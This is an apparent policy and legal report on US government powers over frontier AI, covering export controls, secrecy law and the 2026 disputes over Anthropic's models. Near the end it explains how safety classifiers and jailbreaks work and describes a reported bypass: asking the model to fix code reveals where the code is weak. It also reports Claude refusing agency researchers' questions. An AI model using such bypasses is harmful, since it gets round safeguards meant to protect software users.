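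Those who expect AI to automate AI research reply that it could avoid the slow process Ding describes. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but AI might do much of the adaptation itself. Only a handful of laboratories would need to adopt it before progress sped up. If automated research made progress ten times faster and the follower stayed four months behind, the leader would be ahead by the equivalent of 40 months of progress at the earlier pace.

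Whether progress would keep accelerating depends partly on how quickly ideas become harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past efficiency gains that acceleration is a real possibility. A simple version of their model assumes that AI software efficiency is proportional to R<sup>r</sup>, where R is all the research done so far and r measures the returns to research. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the research it can do each month, so R also grows at a rate proportional to R<sup>r</sup>. Each doubling of R then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1.

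Automated AI researchers still need chips to run experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra automated researchers will mostly wait for results, and the country with more chips will keep an advantage that better software can't easily remove.

The disagreement is largely about how much of the work of turning a discovery into usable power AI can do by itself. In cyber operations it might do almost all of it, because the weapon is software, but a new drone still needs factories, trials and trained crews. The argument that AI could give a decisive advantage is therefore fairly strong for cyber operations and weaker for war in general, unless automated research goes much further than anyone has yet shown.

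### A rule for model weights

The Biden administration tried to serve both aims with one regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, issued it. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) promised to advance innovation while protecting national security. The rule sorted countries into tiers for buying advanced chips, and according to the law firm Steptoe (2025), it would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

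Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) reports that BIS would have presumed against granting one. By Epoch AI's estimates, the threshold was two and a half times the compute used for OpenAI's o1 and 25 times that used for DeepSeek-R1, so the rule would mainly have affected later models.

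The control covered only closed weights (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*). It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or a listed close ally, provided they stored the weights securely and outside arms-embargoed countries (AGORA, 2025, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*). But a foreign company that trained a large enough closed model abroad on chips subject to American rules would have needed a licence to export it.

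The rule restricted only the file containing the model's weights, so a developer could still have sold foreign customers access to the model. This would have protected the weights at little commercial cost. The licence requirement imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, however, restricted access to the model.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections concern the harms of restriction, and the administration did not dispute in the announcement that the weights of advanced models were worth protecting.

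The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the order not to enforce it was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that the original rule was therefore still legally in effect. BIS formally removed the weights control on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

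Instead of the rule, the administration wanted to promote AI exports. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications. In its regulatory agenda, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026), BIS promised a simpler framework for "enabling the secure deployment of advanced U.S. AI technology abroad". Exports also have a security purpose. Foreign customers who depend on American chips and models have less reason to buy Chinese ones, and Washington can threaten to cut them off, though each threat gives them more reason to look for another supplier.

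### Selling chips to a rival

American policy is least consistent on chip sales to China. Until January 2026 BIS normally refused licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but no longer the company's newest. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

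The conditions for a sale show that the United States is trying to earn money from China without weakening its own position against it. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Shipments of any one product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen the people who use its chips remotely.

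By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 such chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) attributes these figures to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The figures count approvals rather than completed sales, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

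Even so, the quantities are large. An H200 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If Tencent received all 150,000 chips and ran them together at 40% of their maximum speed, it could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three weeks. The Biden administration had wanted to require a licence to export the weights of models trained with more operations than that.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, but the government has become stricter about this. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that companies headquartered in China need a licence to receive advanced chips wherever they are located (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Many companies thought they could still use chips that somebody else owned. In November Jensen Huang temporarily resigned from Nvidia amid an inquiry involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Days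 later BIS issued a rule on remote access.

Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide chips to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this amount equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of maximum speed, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold therefore affects many customers who could not train a frontier model, though they could run one or experiment with smaller ones.

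Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also require a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in America. Yet Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will presume approval for most applications to supply the United Arab Emirates and will judge licences for data centres serving Chinese customers case by case.

Part of the explanation is that different officials hold the two views of AI, as a weapon and as an industry. BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The same week, President Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing" (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal,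 Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*).

The policy is coherent if selling older chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers without helping it catch up. But that depends on how many chips are sold as well as how good they are, since a developer can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The 50% cap is generous if China's main disadvantage is a shortage of compute.

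### The state as shareholder

The US government has also begun to buy shares in companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, much of it from grants it had already promised the company. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts government stakes in 40 companies by November 2026 and regards them as bids for control.

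The government's purchase of Intel shares gave it little formal power over the company. According to an opinion article in Observer, the government received no board seat and no right to inside information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board. The article argues that many of the 49 equity and similar deals made since January 2025, worth $30.8 billion, risk giving companies money with too few conditions. Officials may still influence Intel informally.

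The proposals for AI developers differ mainly in how much power they would give the state. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders that would take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and pay the proceeds to the public. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each board. That would be partial nationalisation, though the bill's main purpose is to share profits.

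OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he liked the general idea but could not support 50% (Los Angeles Times, *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground*, 2026). He later suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% to American sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Trump has spoken of a "partnership with the American public". All three justify public ownership by the money AI will make, so their proposals are not securitising moves.

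A government stake in an AI developer could make later restrictions more or less likely. A government that owned half of a developer would bear half of any profit lost to its own export controls, which gives it a reason to avoid them. But if it also held half the board seats, it could delay a model or refuse a customer without issuing a public order. A 5% stake without special rights would have little effect either way.

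### Secrets that companies already keep

Much of the secrecy that a military policy would require already exists for commercial reasons. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and methods out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. With o1 in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

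AI developers already limit access to their best methods and require staff to keep them confidential, which makes state restriction easier. An official can deal with a few companies instead of thousands of academics, and a secrecy order would interrupt little publication. The order would also be less likely to face a lawsuit like Daniel Bernstein's, because a company that never intended to publish a method has little reason to sue for the right to publish it.

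Commercial secrecy also makes restriction less necessary when the company and the state want to keep the same information from the same people. They often do, since a method that would help a Chinese laboratory would usually help an American competitor too. The company then pays for the security, and the state avoids the delays that compartmentalisation caused in the Manhattan Project.

A company needs to keep a secret only until it has earned enough from it, while a state may want to keep the same secret for decades. Trade secret law allows rivals to discover a method independently or work it out from a product. California, where many leading developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that would stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can also decide that publishing a model's weights would attract more customers than keeping them secret.

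Companies that guard against competitors may still be poorly protected against a foreign intelligence service, which can bribe or threaten employees. Stronger defences would cost money and slow research, and much of the benefit would go to the country rather than the company. A state that regards AI as a weapon may therefore want to pay for better security or require it, even if it does not want to run the research.

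Commercial secrecy also keeps information from the government. Officials who cannot see how a model works, or how well a company protects it, have to trust what the company tells them. Although this secrecy spares the state the trouble of classifying research, it can also give officials a reason to demand access.

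## The legal powers of the United States government

Officials need a legal power to change how a company guards its secrets or whom it sells to. Congress designed the main American powers for patents, nuclear weapons, wartime factories and hostile suppliers, not for frontier AI. The president sets the general rules on classification.

| Power | What it reaches | Who decides | How fast | Main limit |
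|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Officials with classification authority | At once | Purely private research |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Commissioner for Patents, at a security agency's request | After filing | Inventors who don't apply |
| Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear weapons and fuel data, whoever produces it | Department of Energy | Automatic | Anything not nuclear |
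| Export Control Reform Act | Exports, and releases to foreigners | Commerce Department | Same day, by private letter | Published work |
| Defense Production Act | Supplies, services and business information for national defence | President and chosen agencies | Days to weeks | Expires unless Congress renews it |
| Emergency economic powers | Dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | President, usually through the Treasury | Same day, once an emergency exists | Informational materials |
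| Supply-chain statutes | Products in government systems and contract work | Agency heads | Same day, if urgent | Private customers |

### Secrecy powers

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, an official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it. The information must also fit one of eight categories, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. A company's own training method might fit that category, but the government doesn't own or control it unless the company developed it under a contract that gives the government control of the results.

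A president could delete the ownership condition without asking Congress, but this would have a limited effect because the order mainly binds federal employees and contractors who have agreed to follow security rules. A president can't create a crime by executive order, so a researcher who has signed nothing could be prosecuted only for breaking a statute.

The Invention Secrecy Act binds private inventors, but only after they apply for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can keep renewing it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention risks up to two years in prison. According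 to Patent Office figures, just over 6,000 orders were in force in September 2022, most of them renewals.

The Atomic Energy Act covers information by subject, so it can apply to an AI model. A correct bomb design is Restricted Data whether a physicist or a chatbot works it out. A developer could therefore possess nuclear secrets without knowing it, and can't easily check because only people with clearances know what is secret. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads.

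No court has decided whether the weights of a model that can produce a nuclear weapon design are Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. The weights contain no readable design, and the model produces one only when someone asks the right questions. If the Act covered only the answers, a developer could comply by blocking them. If it covered the weights, the Department of Energy could restrict the whole model, including capabilities unrelated to weapons. Under either reading, the Act does not cover a general method for training models more cheaply.

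### Powers over trade and production

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually works from a published list, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for stopping sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A company that ignores one risks criminal penalties. Congress also exempted these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge unreasonable agency decisions. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

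The deemed-export rule extends these controls to foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules exclude material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as a journal article or a paper on a public website. A company may therefore need a licence to show a foreign employee an unpublished document, but not after posting it on a public website.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury runs most sanctions under this law, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and data. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this limit when they blocked restrictions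 on the video app TikTok. The limit would apply more clearly to a research paper than to TikTok.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and to fulfil it before other orders. The government can also use the Act to demand business information, as it did to obtain safety reports under the 2023 executive order on AI. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

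It is unsettled whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic provide its models without usage restrictions. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier refuse an order for a service it doesn't perform, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage policy is such a term and that an unrestricted model is a different product. The government would answer that a company can't use its terms to defeat a law about national defence.

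The Act also expires unless Congress keeps extending it. Its authority lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress later moved the expiry date from January to 30 September 2026, with a few provisions exempt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Any order under the main provisions after that date will need a further extension. A bill to revise the Act passed its House committee by 41 votes to none in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), so the Act's powers have support in both parties.

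### Suppliers the government distrusts

Two statutes let agencies exclude a supplier as a security risk. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the Secretary of Defense to keep a company out of sensitive national security systems. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, allows an agency head to bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. The supplier normally receives notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can postpone both in urgent cases. The supplier then has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit to review the decision.

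The Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026, and the courts reached opposite results. In August the federal district court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. In September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 refers to "any person" and includes the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive.

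That reading gives agencies wide discretion, since developers train nearly every commercial model to refuse something. In a dissent quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen Henderson objected that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat.

The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and should have given it notice beforehand, because there was no urgency. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, and that prompt notice afterwards was enough. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic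 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to treat the § 4713 exclusion as fully in force. But neither statute controls what a supplier researches or sells to private customers. The Secretary also told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government later conceded in court that no statute authorised this.

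### Is a foreigner's prompt an export?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two models. The order applied export law to people who were only using a model, which gives them text but does not transfer the weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of technology-transfer laws.

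The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay from the same month and the most detailed analysis so far, argues that Commerce's position is weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a customer of a hosted model sees neither its weights nor its source code. Commerce explained in its 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

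Commerce could answer that access to a model might amount to a slow release, because a rival who asked enough questions could copy much of what the model can do through distillation. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from machine-readable object code. A skilled engineer can partly do this, yet the rules expressly exclude giving object code to a foreigner in the United States from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access a deemed export either.

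The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a better argument for the government. Some answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information necessary to build a restricted item. The user receives such an answer, so this argument avoids the problem of release. But it supports requiring a licence for particular answers, and the June order covered the models as a whole. The order also did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help to build.

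The order was also much broader than the rule it cited, which concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia. A narrower order would have been easier to defend. Export regulations separately require Americans to get a licence before providing services that support such users, even when nothing is exported. Commerce could probably use that requirement to stop a developer from serving a Chinese military-intelligence unit, but not to cut off civilian users in countries such as Canada.

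The Biden-era control-list category for model weights was formally still in the regulations in June, although the Harvard Law Review essay says the Trump administration had rescinded it, so Commerce couldn't easily have put the models on the list. The category would have made little difference, because it covered exports of weights and a hosted model's weights stay where they are.

Anthropic had one more possible defence, the exclusion for published software. This seems weaker than its other arguments because, although anyone could pay to use the models, nobody could download them and pass them on.

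No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, claiming that the order exceeded both export law and the emergency economic powers (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The government rescinded the order about a week later, and Legion dropped its case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026 avoids the question because it requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre rather than to let a foreigner use them. Congress may also doubt that remote use is already an export. In 2024 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under the export statute, which it would not have needed to do if the statute plainly covered it.

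A court would therefore probably strike down a ban on every foreign user if a developer pursued the case to judgment, though judges can be cautious about overruling the executive in an apparent emergency. However, a judgment can take months, and in June the models were offline for only 18 days. A company that complies with a legally doubtful order while it negotiates may get its product back online sooner than one that sues.

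### What the Constitution protects

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to stop speech before publication. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a prior restraint on a newspaper but suggested that the government might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it refused to block publication of a classified history of the Vietnam War. All nine justices wrote separately, and the usual test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who would allow a ban only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Publishing troopships' sailing dates would meet this test because an enemy would need no other information to sink the ships.

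Mark and Scher contrast these bans with *administrative prior restraints*, such as a licensing scheme for films. The Supreme Court allows some of these restraints if the agency decides quickly, a court reviews the decision promptly, and the government must justify a refusal. Mark and Scher expect a well-designed system for approving model releases to survive on this basis, but think a ban on publishing research would face the stricter test.

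How much protection a developer gets depends partly on what it wants to publish. Papers get the most, because they exist to explain something to readers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research from universities and probably from companies too, though perhaps less strongly. Protection for source code is less certain. *Bernstein*, the encryption case, left no binding precedent, but in 2001, in a case about software for copying DVDs, another appeals court held that code is speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea in it.

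The status of weights is the least certain. The main reason to doubt that they are speech is that people can't read them as they read a paper or source code. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and some developers publish them for that purpose. Even if this persuaded a court that weights are speech, the reasoning in the DVD case would let the government restrict the file because of what it can do. Officials couldn't easily use that argument against a paper on a training method, because the harm they fear comes from readers understanding it.

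The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that this property can include trade secrets. If officials copied a company's model weights, the company would still have a working model, but it could argue that it had lost the exclusivity that made the weights valuable. Companies rarely win compensation for sales lost to export controls, because courts treat the controls as regulation rather than as a taking of property. The government usually pays after it takes the property, so the right to compensation makes seizure expensive but does not prevent it.

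The executive also needs authority from Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. More recently, under the *major questions doctrine*, the Court has required an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing or classification scheme for AI would need a new statute. That is probably right for a permanent scheme. However, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, and the government would certainly describe an AI restriction as a matter of national security or foreign policy.

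### A cheaper way to train a model

Suppose a private laboratory in California finds a way to train a frontier model for a tenth of the usual cost. The laboratory has no federal funding or contracts, and it plans to post a paper online in a week. Security officials want to stop the publication.

US officials can't classify a laboratory's AI paper under Executive Order 13526 if the government neither owns nor controls the method it describes. If the laboratory sends officials a courtesy copy, they can classify their own assessment of it, but the original still belongs to the laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply unless the paper contains nuclear secrets.

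A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act could lawfully stop publication if the laboratory had already filed for a patent. American patent law gives inventors a year after publishing to apply, so a laboratory that fears an order can publish first. Publishing first would forfeit patent rights in most other countries, which might matter to a company that expected to license the method. A company that filed early to protect those rights would be the easiest to stop from publishing.

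During the week before publication, Commerce could issue an export order, an "is informed" letter requiring the laboratory to get a licence before sharing the unpublished method with foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Until it had one, the laboratory would have to keep the final draft from them. But once the paper is online for anyone to read, it counts as published and falls outside the export rules. Commerce might claim that posting the paper is itself an unlicensed export, or it might narrow the exclusion for published work. Either would turn the licence requirement into a ban on speech, and the Justice Department concluded in 1978 that controlling cryptographers' publications this way would be unconstitutional.

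The Defense Production Act might let officials demand details of the method, and perhaps buy early access to it, but it gives them no clear way to stop the paper. The emergency economic powers exclude informational materials. The government could use the supply-chain statutes to exclude the laboratory from future contracts, but this wouldn't stop publication, and it would have little effect on a laboratory with no government contracts. If officials said they were punishing the laboratory for the paper, they would also give it a good First Amendment claim.

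The government's remaining option is an ordinary lawsuit. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, and in 1971 the *New York Times* had to stop printing the Pentagon Papers for 15 days. To get a lasting injunction, the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The method would cause harm only after a rival had read the paper, assembled the chips, trained a model and misused it. Many other readers would use the same method for medicine or accounting, and other researchers might rediscover it within months. The government would have a better case if the paper showed how to build a cyber weapon that worked on the day of publication.

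If the laboratory insisted on publishing, it would probably succeed, so officials would do better to ask it for a delay. They could offer money, a contract or access to computing power, and a laboratory that accepted a classified contract might give the government the control that Executive Order 13526 requires for classification. A company that sells access to models might well agree, because it wouldn't want to give competitors a tenfold saving, but a university group that wanted credit for the discovery probably wouldn't.

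### What a born-secret rule would need

To make such a method secret from its creation, Congress would first have to define which methods the law covers. When Congress wrote the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, it could name a few subjects, such as the design of atomic weapons. But a definition like "methods that reduce the cost of training an AI model" would cover much of computer science, including research on faster chips and work by students who have no interest in frontier AI. A rule limited to very large savings on the most capable models would be narrower, but researchers often can't know how much a method saves until they have tried it at scale.

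New methods of separating isotopes became secret only once they showed promise, and that rule may be a better model for AI than strict birth secrecy. An AI law could require developers to report methods that pass a specified test and to delay publication while an agency decides whether to classify them. This would restrict fewer harmless ideas, but it would miss anything researchers had discussed before the test.

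The law would also need to set penalties for unauthorised disclosure, allow the government to seek injunctions, and give an agency the power to classify and release methods. Private researchers would need clearances to continue their own work, which would be a particular problem for laboratories with many foreign employees. Compensating owners who could no longer license or publish a method would make property lawsuits less likely to succeed. Prompt review by a judge, with the government bearing the burden of proof, would help the law survive First Amendment challenges, though the strict test for prior restraints would probably still apply. Mark and Scher also warn that the usual rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. If an agency took a year to decide whether a method was secret, someone else would often have published it by then.

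Congress could choose a less ambitious law. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an agency to review the security risks of frontier models, with emergency powers over them. The agency could act on a finished model without deciding which ideas are secret, so it would avoid the hardest constitutional problem. It would also leave the laboratory in California free to publish. A born-secret rule could stop that laboratory from publishing, but it would not bind researchers in Beijing or Paris who found the same method.

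## United States interventions in frontier AI in 2026

The US government intervened in frontier AI at least nine times between March and early December 2026, not counting its rules on chip exports. Only two had legal force against a developer, and both targeted Anthropic. In the others, officials made requests, reached voluntary agreements or set up new bodies, though in one case they may only have held discussions.

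| When | Intervention | Instrument | What it restricted | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From March | Exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon contracts | Two procurement statutes | Use in Pentagon work | Limited control |
| 2 June | Executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary access before release | Nothing | None |
| 12–30 June | Licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law | Use by foreigners, and in practice by everyone | Control |
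| Late June | Limits on GPT-5.6 | Request | Release | Control by request |
| August | Evaluation framework | Unpublished arrangement | Not disclosed | Unclear |
| September | White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Nothing | None |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Task force | Nothing so far | None |
| November | Return of Nvidia's chief executive | Reported talk of the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon denies | Nothing | None |
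| Reported in December | Pause in cryptography research | Reported request | Research | Closure by request |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let it use their AI models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic resisted most, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, although this put a $200 million contract at risk.

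In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on the use of Claude. On 3 March he instead declared the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes and barred its products from Pentagon contracts. He had first treated Claude as something the armed forces needed badly enough to commandeer, and then as something they could not safely rely on. These positions are consistent only if the danger lay in Anthropic's conditions and not in the model.

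The government's evidence in court fits that reading. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. But the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version of Claude for government users, after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government kept using ClaudeGov after designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

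A federal judge in California struck down one of the two exclusions on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Unless a rehearing reverses that ruling, the Pentagon can still order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), contractors have to remove them only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

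The exclusion was a limited form of control. It went further than a customer's refusal to buy a product, because the Pentagon could also stop its contractors and their subcontractors from using Claude in Pentagon projects. Anthropic could still train and release models, publish, and sell to everyone else. The Pentagon based its case on the company's refusals rather than on poor security.

### What Mythos could do

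The June intervention was about a model's capabilities. Software vulnerabilities are mistakes that let an outsider take over a machine or read its data. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 can find and exploit them better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Defenders can use this skill to repair flaws before anyone attacks, and attackers can use it to break in. Releasing Mythos to everyone at once would probably favour attackers for a while, because a defender has to write a repair and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Anthropic therefore limited Mythos at first to a group of partners "to secure the world's most critical software" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The programme, Project Glasswing, includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

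On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Some of these were *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block it when the user seems to be asking for help with an attack.

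A classifier that blocks only plainly dangerous requests may let a cleverly worded one through. Anthropic therefore set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as well, which it calls a safety margin. A *jailbreak*, or way around the classifiers, may give a user only harmless material that the margin would have blocked. A more serious jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and the worst kind, a *universal* jailbreak, unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but that it expected someone eventually would.

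Mythos raised the national security risk of a safeguard failure. When a weaker model's safeguards fail, the user usually gets help that was available elsewhere. If Fable's safeguards had failed completely, anyone with an account could have had a better tool for breaking into computers than nearly every human expert has, so even a government that had never cared about jailbreaks had a reason to worry about this one.

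### The licence requirement of June

Within three days of Fable's release, security researchers at another company, Amazon, reported a way around its safeguards. Rasser says that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, relayed the finding to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. About 24 hours of scrambling followed.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the directive in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers but kept its other models running.

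Anthropic had received only a verbal description of the problem. As it understood the technique, a user asked Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so the user also learns where the code is weak. Programmers make similar requests every day, which would explain how this one got past the classifiers. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known.

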